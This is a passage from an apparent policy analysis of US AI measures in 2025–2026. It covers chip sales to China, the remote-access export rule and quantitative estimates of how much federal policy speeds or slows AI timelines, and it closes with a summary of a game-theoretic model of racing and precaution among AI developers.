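Cruz, Lummis and Trump all cited China as a reason to restrain the states, and the timing fits, since R1 had alarmed Congress a few months before the hearing. But other motives would very probably have been enough to prompt these attempts. Companies wanted one set of rules, Cruz objected to regulation on principle, and Moreno defended the moratorium only on interstate commerce grounds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised Cruz for seeking a national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws, and its member businesses would have wanted that even without competition from China.

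The moratorium's defeat is better evidence of how strong the race argument was than its proposal. Concern about China and the wish for fewer rules both favored the moratorium, so its introduction cannot show which mattered. When it reached the Senate, Blackburn and the governors put issues that Republican voters could see ahead of the race argument. That argument had been strong enough to get the moratorium through the House by one vote, in a bill that most members supported for other reasons.

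## Selling AI chips to China

American officials and executives used the race with China to argue both that the United States had to withhold Nvidia's chips from Chinese companies and that it had to sell them. In 2025, the Trump administration adopted both positions on the same chip, the H20, within about three months.

### Withhold the chips or sell them

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a leading advocate of withholding AI chips from China. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in July 2026, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Biden's officials had based the 2022 export controls on this position, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, shares it. Its supporters are mainly concerned with the contests over AGI and military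 power. If computing power decides who builds the most capable systems, every chip sold to China reduces the American lead.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues for selling AI chips to China. He says restrictions give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, "a protected home market" in which to grow and set standards, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. Sacks and Commerce Secretary Lutnick made similar arguments in 2025. They hope Chinese companies will remain dependent on Nvidia's chips, largely because of software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled engineers. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei earns less to spend on its next chip. The argument concerns exports and the economic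 use of AI, and Huang warns that Huawei could repeat its success in 5G telephone networks by selling AI equipment around the world.

Both men also have a commercial interest. Nvidia earns money from the sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models that would improve with more chips.

They disagree less about principle than these slogans suggest. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He has also said the government should not permit every sale. In practice, they therefore disagree about how advanced the chips sold to China may be and how many it may buy.

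| Chip | Computing performance (TPP) | Compared with the H20 | Memory bandwidth | Position in China, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | 1 | 4.0 TB/s | License required since April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 5 times | 3.2 TB/s | Made and sold in China |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 7 times | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 15 times | 8.0 TB/s | Barred |

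American regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Training a large model depends heavily on TPP, so the H20, which has a low TPP, is poorly suited to it. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the H20 does this faster than Huawei's 910C and not much slower than the H200. Nvidia designed the H20 this way to stay within Biden's 2023 export limits.

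### From the tiered rule to the H200

A week before he left office, Biden tried to control where advanced chips went with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where each could generally import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or more if data center operators met security conditions. The rule also put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

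The middle tier was partly aimed at China, because Chinese companies could rent chips in third countries or have them smuggled from there. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centers over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of that capacity was for Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's parent.

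On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That week Trump was visiting the Gulf, where governments wanted to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the department also warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export law, and that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use. This suited the export version of the race argument, since it made American chips easier to buy and Huawei's riskier to use. But withdrawing the rule also left Chinese companies a way to rent the chips they could not buy.

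The department had meanwhile taken the opposite approach to sales inside China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chips there, citing the risk that they could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. On 14 July, four days after Huang met Trump at the White House, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

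Lutnick defended the reversal by saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also said the administration had made the H20 part of a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip a negotiating tool. Under a deal Trump made in August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent, and called the H20 obsolete. A payment does not reduce a security risk, so the deal made sense only if he thought the sales were safe or the money was worth the risk.

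Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Officials summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. The company sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. He did not allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China. His announcement emphasized American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny licenses for H200 sales to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The government collects its share through a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, which gets around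 the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Allowing sales of the H200 was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 is about seven times as powerful by the US government's measure and somewhat better than Huawei's 910C, so a Chinese laboratory could use it to train frontier models.

### Approved, shipped and rented

Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the department approved more than 879,000. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released these figures on 19 November 2026 in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to company totals in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), 272,000 of the approved chips were to go to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the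 carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes support China's military. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, each with the same raw computing performance as an H200.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that "minimal exports" of the H200 had taken place, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Nvidia told investors that H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended that month. It also reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling as many H200s as its US licenses allowed, according to EconoTimes. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

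Chinese customers found it easier to rent the computing power of advanced AI chips than to buy the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to countries near China, where operators built data centers to rent Chinese customers the use of chips they could not import. Commerce had advised that export law did not cover this service, because the customer received no hardware or software.

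On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule against this practice, effective three days later. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the first figure from TechCrunch. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Most chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also require a license.

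The limit is low enough to slow the training of large models. With 750 chips of similar power, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3 instead of two. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest service, but it would have trouble training a new frontier model with them. Enforcement is less certain, because exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are, and some of those will hide behind shell companies.

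The same rule formally repealed Biden's tiers, although it addressed one of the problems the tiers were meant to solve. For eighteen months, the United States had neither the old limits nor a clear replacement.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have rented or smuggled many American chips that they could not buy, which suggests that they needed them badly and that the alternatives were not as good. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips but had gone back to Nvidia's for training after repeated failures.

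The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. The controls caused only part of the chip shortage, because Chinese companies earn far less than American ones and would have bought fewer chips anyway. The controls also had gaps. Nvidia legally sold China the H800, which was almost as good as its best chip, until late 2023, and companies could stockpile chips before each new restriction.

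By most estimates, Chinese models are six to eight months behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories would at best have matched American ones without the export controls, the controls have delayed them by at most about that long, and perhaps by much less.

This is an upper limit on the present delay only. Overtaking American laboratories would take many more chips than distilling their models does, so the controls may do more to prevent a Chinese lead than to delay each new Chinese model. Huang objects that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. R1 partly supports this, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers with more chips can use them too.

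### Would sales slow Huawei?

American chip sales hurt Huawei only if they take customers it could otherwise have supplied. That was doubtful in 2025, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand and would lose little to a competitor as long as it could sell every chip it made. American controls on chipmaking tools held back its Chinese manufacturer, and Huawei was also short of advanced memory. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, largely because Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan.

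Under those conditions, H200s add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. If all the H200s approved by May 2026 had arrived, they would have provided more than five times the computing performance of the chips Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025. Chinese laboratories could have used them to run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. Sales could therefore help China reach a given level of AI sooner while raising American revenue. Nvidia could spend some of that revenue on better chips for American customers, but making H200s also uses scarce memory and factory capacity that could be used to make chips for those customers.

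The argument for sales is stronger if Huawei overcomes its production problems, because it would then need buyers, and a Chinese market full of Nvidia chips would make them harder to find. Huang told investors in May 2025 that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion and that restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors. If Nvidia lost that market, Chinese developers could also have a reason to tune their popular open models for Huawei's hardware, which would help Huawei sell it abroad.

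But the Chinese government can also see the danger of depending on American chips. It was funding a domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and it held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200 when Washington allowed them. American policy can make Chinese companies dependent only if Beijing lets them buy, and Beijing can limit purchases to what they need until Huawei is ready to supply them. The evidence so far is therefore against the dependence argument for chips as good as the H200. The argument is stronger for the H20, which gave Chinese companies a reason to keep using Nvidia's software without helping them much with training.

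### Trade, lobbying and the race

Officials cited rivalry with China as a reason for nearly every one of these decisions, so the rivalry cannot explain why the administration restricted the H20 chip in April and released it in July. China was no less a rival by July, but the state of the trade talks had changed, and Lutnick and Bessent both said publicly that the H20 had been part of those talks.

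Two other decisions fit the same explanation, because a government concerned only with the race would have had little reason to make them. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, but that November, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In June 2026 Reuters reported that the department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions (via AsiaOne).

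Nvidia's lobbying is the other rival explanation. Huang met Trump shortly before both the H20 and H200 decisions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) concluded from his answers to House investigators that he was close to the White House. The meetings do not prove he changed Trump's mind, and Trump also wanted the revenue. But commercial interests and trade bargaining together would probably have produced both decisions even without the dependence argument, which gave officials an additional security reason for them.

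The remote-access rule is a more mixed case. China was the stated reason, and the concern was not new, since the House had passed a bill on the subject in January 2026. But the timing owed much to a scandal. Four days before the rule, Huang had resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American authorities believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. Huang denies giving her confidential information, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy for Biden, said the controversy drove the rule. Commerce issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S.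 AI tech* reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

In 2022, Biden put the US computing lead ahead of chip sales. Trump gave up part of that lead for revenue and calmer relations with China. He still kept Blackwell chips out of China through November 2026, although Nvidia would have profited from selling them and Beijing would have had more reason to want them.

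## Whether the policy shift shortens timelines

Compared with a continuation of Biden's policies, Trump's 2025 measures probably moved the arrival of AGI by weeks, or a few months at most, unless electricity becomes a hard limit on AI later in the decade. The two presidents differed less on construction than on safety. Biden had already offered developers federal land and faster permits, and most companies were building on private land without either president's help.

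Federal policy can bring capable AI sooner by increasing the supply of compute, electricity and talent, loosening rules, and providing public money. Most of these work by changing how much compute developers have, so their effect on timelines depends largely on how much time a given amount of extra compute saves.

### Converting compute into time

Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold every year, and a policy gives developers a fraction x more than they would otherwise have had at each date. Developers then reach any given amount of compute earlier by

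time saved in years = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The extra compute puts a developer where it would have been s years later, so g^s must equal 1 + x, and solving for s gives the formula.

If developers' compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about every five months. Having twice as much would therefore let them reach a given level of compute only about five months sooner, and having 10 percent more would save about 0.7 months.

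Better algorithms also let developers get the same result from less hardware, so the faster algorithms improve, the less time extra hardware saves. If algorithms improve threefold a year while hardware grows fivefold, "effective" compute grows 15-fold, and doubling the hardware saves only about three months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives higher estimates than earlier work, but broadly consistent ones.

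Three months may be too low, because developers also use compute to discover better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. If a policy doubled the compute for both training and experiments, their equations imply that algorithms would eventually improve too, and the saving would return to five months.

| Compute available, compared with no policy | Saved at fivefold growth | Saved at 15-fold effective growth | Saved at twofold growth |
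|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 0.7 months | 0.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% more | 3.0 months | 1.8 months | 7 months |
| Twice as much | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 12 months |
| 4.5 times as much | 11 months | 7 months | 26 months |

The formula applies only to a compute-limited milestone, meaning a level of ability that developers will reach once they have enough compute. It gives the wrong answer if they are also waiting for a new idea, suitable data or the results of experiments that must run one after another. It also assumes that the extra compute goes to the leading developers and that growth continues at the same rate afterwards.

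The assumed growth rate matters most. If developers cannot get enough electricity, their compute may only double each year, as in the last column of the table. A milestone that needs 100 times today's compute is 6.6 years away at that rate and 2.9 years away at fivefold annual growth. A policy that removed the electricity limit and restored the faster rate would therefore bring the milestone forward by almost four years, far more than a one-time addition of compute would.

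### Federal money and private money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of their spending. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion, Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. The figures cover investment worldwide, including some unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

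The Energy Department's announcements for the Genesis Mission in December 2025 and March 2026 total a little over $600 million, which the four companies invest in about seven and a half hours. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. If the recipients spent all of this money on computing for frontier models, which they will not, it would add about 0.2 percent to the four companies' investment. At fivefold growth, that would bring a milestone forward by about ten hours.

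In July 2025 Congress let companies in every industry deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Under the earlier law, a company buying a server in 2026 would have deducted part of the price at once and the rest over several years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the faster deduction is worth about 2 percent of the server's price. If companies spent the whole gain on more servers, they would reach a given AI milestone four or five days earlier.

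Neither amount does much to change when developers can train a given model. Federal money could still matter for work that the companies neglect, such as models for a particular science, but that work does little to speed up AGI.

### Chips, power and rules

The government has little power to increase the supply of AI chips quickly. Nvidia relies mainly on factories in Taiwan, and new American chip plants take years to build. Supplier delays can also hold back companies that have the money to expand. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

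The government has more influence over electricity. The clearest case of federal help is the campus in Pike County, Ohio, with about eight gigawatts for computers. OpenAI's policy chief expected American AI to need close to 50 gigawatts by 2030. If the whole campus were running by then and nobody would otherwise have built an equivalent elsewhere, it would raise the total from 42 gigawatts to 50, or by 19 percent. That would save 1.3 months at fivefold annual growth. Both assumptions are generous, because the campus is due to open in stages from 2028 and its backers would have looked for other sites. The permitting order and the rescue of old power plants could save more time, but they do little to shorten the long waits for turbines and grid connections.

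Lighter federal rules saved less time. The lapsed reporting duty would have placed almost no burden on developers, and most state laws survived attempts to block them. Rules can also delay a product without delaying the technology behind it. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its researchers could use those models for their own work before any customer had access. A test required before public release would have delayed customers' access, while a limit on training or internal use would have slowed the research too. The 2023 order imposed no such limit. The repeal had a larger effect if continuing Biden's policies would have led to one, but nobody had written such a rule.

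### What an AI Manhattan Project could train

The US-China Commission's proposal would have had a much larger effect than anything Trump or Congress adopted. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, tried to calculate that effect by imagining a government project that pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

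The estimate uses the larger sum and assumes three years of purchases. Four fifths of the money would go to hardware, and each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing every year. The project would then use all the chips for a single 100-day training run, at 40 percent of their theoretical capacity. The result is 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

They also estimated the total from Nvidia's sales. If the company's American revenue kept growing at the same rate, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, enough for roughly 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 operations, by the end of 2027, is between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used to train Grok 3, the largest known training run when they wrote.

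Berg and Ho conclude that such a project could put training compute about two years ahead of its trend. Pooling existing chips would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest single developer, which they equate with roughly one year of growth. The formula gives a similar figure, 11 months for 4.5 times as much compute at fivefold growth a year. The rest of the gain presumably comes from devoting a larger share of the chips to one training run, which would leave fewer for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

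The two-year figure is sensitive to the trend used for comparison. If training runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2027 would be about 19 months ahead of trend. At fivefold growth, it would be about a year ahead.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the power required, 7.4 gigawatts, looks low. At the H100's power draw, 27 million chips would need about 38 gigawatts. Reducing that to 7.4 gigawatts would require chips that are on average five times as efficient, which would take almost five years at the 40 percent annual improvement they assume. They also list 40 percent utilization among the inputs to the power estimate, but a chip running at that rate in training still draws most of its full power. If the true requirement is two or three times as high, their conclusion that electricity would not delay the project becomes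 doubtful.

They acknowledge other difficulties. A war over Taiwan might prompt a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Demand on this scale would raise chip prices. Developers also need time to test smaller versions of a model before a very large training run, and more money cannot shorten all of that work.

In 2026 Amazon alone is investing almost as much as the annual budget of an Apollo-scale project, so a federal program of that size would add less than it seemed to in mid-2025. The government could still contribute mainly by pooling the companies' chips, because the companies compete and none can use the others'. Pooling would save whoever ran the project about a year, but rival companies would have to give up their own attempts to build AGI, which Congress never came close to ordering.

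### When AI progress sped up

If federal policy had a large early effect, AI models should have started improving faster after January 2025. The increase that Epoch AI found came before Trump won the election. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. The best available model gained about eight points a year on this index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on a different measure, the length of software task that a model can complete, accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

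For *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI researchers fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results they had held back. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. That pattern suggests that the pace changed at a particular time. The researchers attribute the change to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and their explanation does not depend on a change of government.

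Since then, the index has risen by a roughly steady 14 to 16 points a year. If the policy had added several months of progress by late 2026, the index should have risen faster.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers unreleased models. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a steady pace with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. The steady public index is therefore compatible with faster internal progress.

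The estimate has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an account on a little-known news site, reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's pace may therefore be a poor guide to the industry's.

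Even if the acceleration is real, federal policy is an unlikely cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of it. Trump's measures on permits and power would work mainly by increasing compute, and they would take time. Berg and Ho note that people usually consider 16 months impressive for building a very large cluster, though xAI once built one in just over four. A cluster started after the permitting order of July 2025 would normally have opened after METR's assessment ended.

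Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how METR divides the credit for that acceleration. He starts from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. AI assistance makes researchers more productive, but they then need more compute to test their ideas, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to provide it. When he accounts for that extra compute, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

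METR's claim is about training compute and Tadepalli's is about compute for experiments, so both could be right. If Tadepalli is right, data centers and electricity matter more for timelines than METR's figures suggest, whether a government wants to speed up AI or slow it down. But it wouldn't follow that Trump's policies supplied the compute, which Anthropic was already paying for.

The dates are therefore evidence against a large effect in the first two years, but a later one remains possible. Most of the planned Stargate capacity is due in late 2028, and developers will need months after that to train models on it. The index may also have stayed on a steady trend because the policy prevented a slowdown, since nobody can observe how the index would have moved without the policy.

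### Policies that slow AI

Trump also adopted measures that unintentionally make AI development slower or more expensive, and they partly cancel the effects of his other policies.

In 2025 Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on imported steel, aluminum and many copper products, which data centers and power equipment use heavily. He exempted chips and servers from the broad tariffs of April 2025, which protected most of a developer's budget. Berg and Ho assume that computing hardware is 80 percent of the cost. If so, tariffs that raised all the other costs by 10 percent would raise the total by 2 percent. That would delay developers by four or five days, about as much time as they gain from the tax deduction.

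In September 2025 Trump set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. A leading laboratory can afford that for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up or a university often cannot. If the fee and other restrictions left American AI research with 5 percent fewer people, software would improve almost 3 percent more slowly in Greenblatt's model. If software accounts for about two fifths of total progress, that would delay a milestone three years away by less than two weeks. The loss would be larger over a decade, because some of the best researchers in American laboratories first came to the country as students.

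Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress rejected most of the cut, but the agency had already canceled more than a thousand grants. Companies now do most of the research on frontier models, so these cuts would hardly affect the next generation of systems. They would do more harm to the supply of new researchers and to early research that has no commercial use yet.

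Developers can often install solar panels and batteries sooner than they can obtain a gas turbine. If the limits on wind and solar left AI developers with 5 percent less compute, they would lose about 0.4 months, almost a third of the generous estimate for Pike County. This measure is the most likely to cause longer delays because it removes a source of power just as companies are starting to run short.

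H200 sales to China could also have slowed American developers by using up scarce memory and factory capacity. The 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 equal about 3 percent of the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the United States. Shipping all of them would have delayed American developers by about a week, but few were shipped, so the actual delay was shorter.

### The case for a larger effect

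The strongest reason to expect federal policy to have a larger effect is that compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that campuses of one to five gigawatts, the size companies were already discussing for 2030, could support training runs between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 operations. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 3's level, they would reach the low end of that range in early 2027 and the high end in early 2029. Training spread across several campuses could exceed that range, but the power available at a single campus might well begin to constrain training within that period. Federal measures that look minor in 2026 could then determine how fast developers can add compute.

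Money could become a limit too. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, which show its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend simply continued. For AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. A policy that kept compute growing at its old rate could therefore shorten timelines by years.

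The evidence for the model comes from two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used the same methods but different amounts of compute, and a single relationship explained about 91 percent of the variation, though it showed signs of weakening for the largest models. The forecast also depends on compute, not researchers, being the bottleneck to new algorithms. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, as METR's report suggests they may, progress could continue when compute growth slows, and the delay would be much shorter.

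Federal policy might also keep compute growing by reassuring investors. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, and the others drew on reserves or raised money. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

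Investors in that position have reason to care what the government does, because a president who publicly supports the builders, promises them electricity and opposes new rules lowers the risk that their data centers will stand idle. Even a small rise in investors' confidence would be worth more than all the direct funding. If it led the four companies to spend 10 percent more, they would invest about $73 billion more a year, over a hundred times the sum announced for the Genesis Mission. When compute grows fivefold a year, a 10 percent increase brings a given level of compute forward by 0.7 months, and a 30 percent increase brings it forward by two months.

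There is little evidence that the policy shift shortens timelines. Son credited Trump's victory for Stargate, but work in Texas had already begun. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, before the policy changed. Their customers seem to be a more important source of confidence than federal policy. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their company's AI budget. If those customers stopped paying, federal encouragement would be unlikely to keep investors in the market, especially since Sacks ruled out a bailout.

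### How much sooner

Nobody has measured how much compute each of these policies added or removed. The table estimates the likely scale from assumptions, most of them generous to the policy in question. It covers a compute-limited milestone around 2028 to 2030, assuming fivefold growth.

| Policy or effect | Assumption behind the largest value | Change in arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts and research money | 0.2% more compute | Up to half a day earlier |
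| Faster tax deduction | 2% more compute | Up to 5 days earlier |
| Permits and power | 19% more compute | Up to 1.3 months earlier |
| Lighter rules | Developers avoid one pause of two weeks | Up to 2 weeks earlier |
| Investor confidence | 30% more compute | Up to 2 months earlier |
| Tariffs | 2% less compute | Up to 5 days later |
| Visa fees and research cuts | 5% fewer researchers for three years | Up to 2 weeks later |
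| Limits on wind and solar | 5% less compute | Up to 12 days later |
| H200 sales to China | 3% less compute | Up to 1 week later |

If every policy that speeds up AI development had its largest effect and those that slow it down had none, the milestone would arrive about four months early. In the opposite case, it would arrive about a month late. An advance of about one month seems most likely, because construction in Pike County probably replaces some that would have happened elsewhere, and investors had their own reasons to keep spending. If AI research is already moving twice as fast as before, all the effects from compute shrink further, since developers would need less time to make up any given difference.

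Electricity is the main uncertainty. If a shortage cut the growth of compute to twofold a year, the extra power in the table would save three months instead of 1.3. Federal action that ended such a shortage could bring the milestone forward by a year or more. The measures of 2025 are not well suited to ending one, because most do little about turbines and grid connections. Wright's request for national connection rules may therefore matter more for timelines than the measures Trump announced with Stargate or the AI Action Plan.

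## Whether the race argument prevents a slowdown or an agreement

Government policy can also bring AGI sooner by preventing a delay that developers or governments would otherwise choose. If American companies would have spent an extra year testing a system but skip it for fear of China, AGI arrives a year sooner, even without another data center. Trump's measures on power, money and rules probably save only about a month.

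In 2026 Trump used the race argument to reject a general slowdown. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for weeks, and the United States and China began talks about AI accidents.

### A model of racing and precaution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precaution is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a precaution of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

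Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and faces a reckless rival at 0.7. The rival takes no precautions, so its score is 0.7. The leader can take precautions of just under 0.3 and stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is about 70 percent. If the leader believes the rival is at 0.9, it has to keep its precautions just under 0.1 to feel sure of staying ahead, and the chance rises to about 90 percent, even if the rival is still at 0.7. An exaggerated account of Chinese progress could therefore be as dangerous as real progress.

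The example assumes that each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call this an enmity of 1, while a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. Call the leader's precaution p, its lead L and the enmity e. The rival can win only with a precaution just under p − L, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, the result is worth p(1 − e) to it on average. The leader can raise its precaution until the two are equal:

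p − L = p(1 − e), so p = L / e

up to the maximum of 1. With less enmity, the rival has less reason to gamble and the leader can be more careful:

| Lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. In a model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. Better intelligence about Chinese laboratories therefore may not calm the race. An agreement to be careful depends instead on information about the precautions each side takes.

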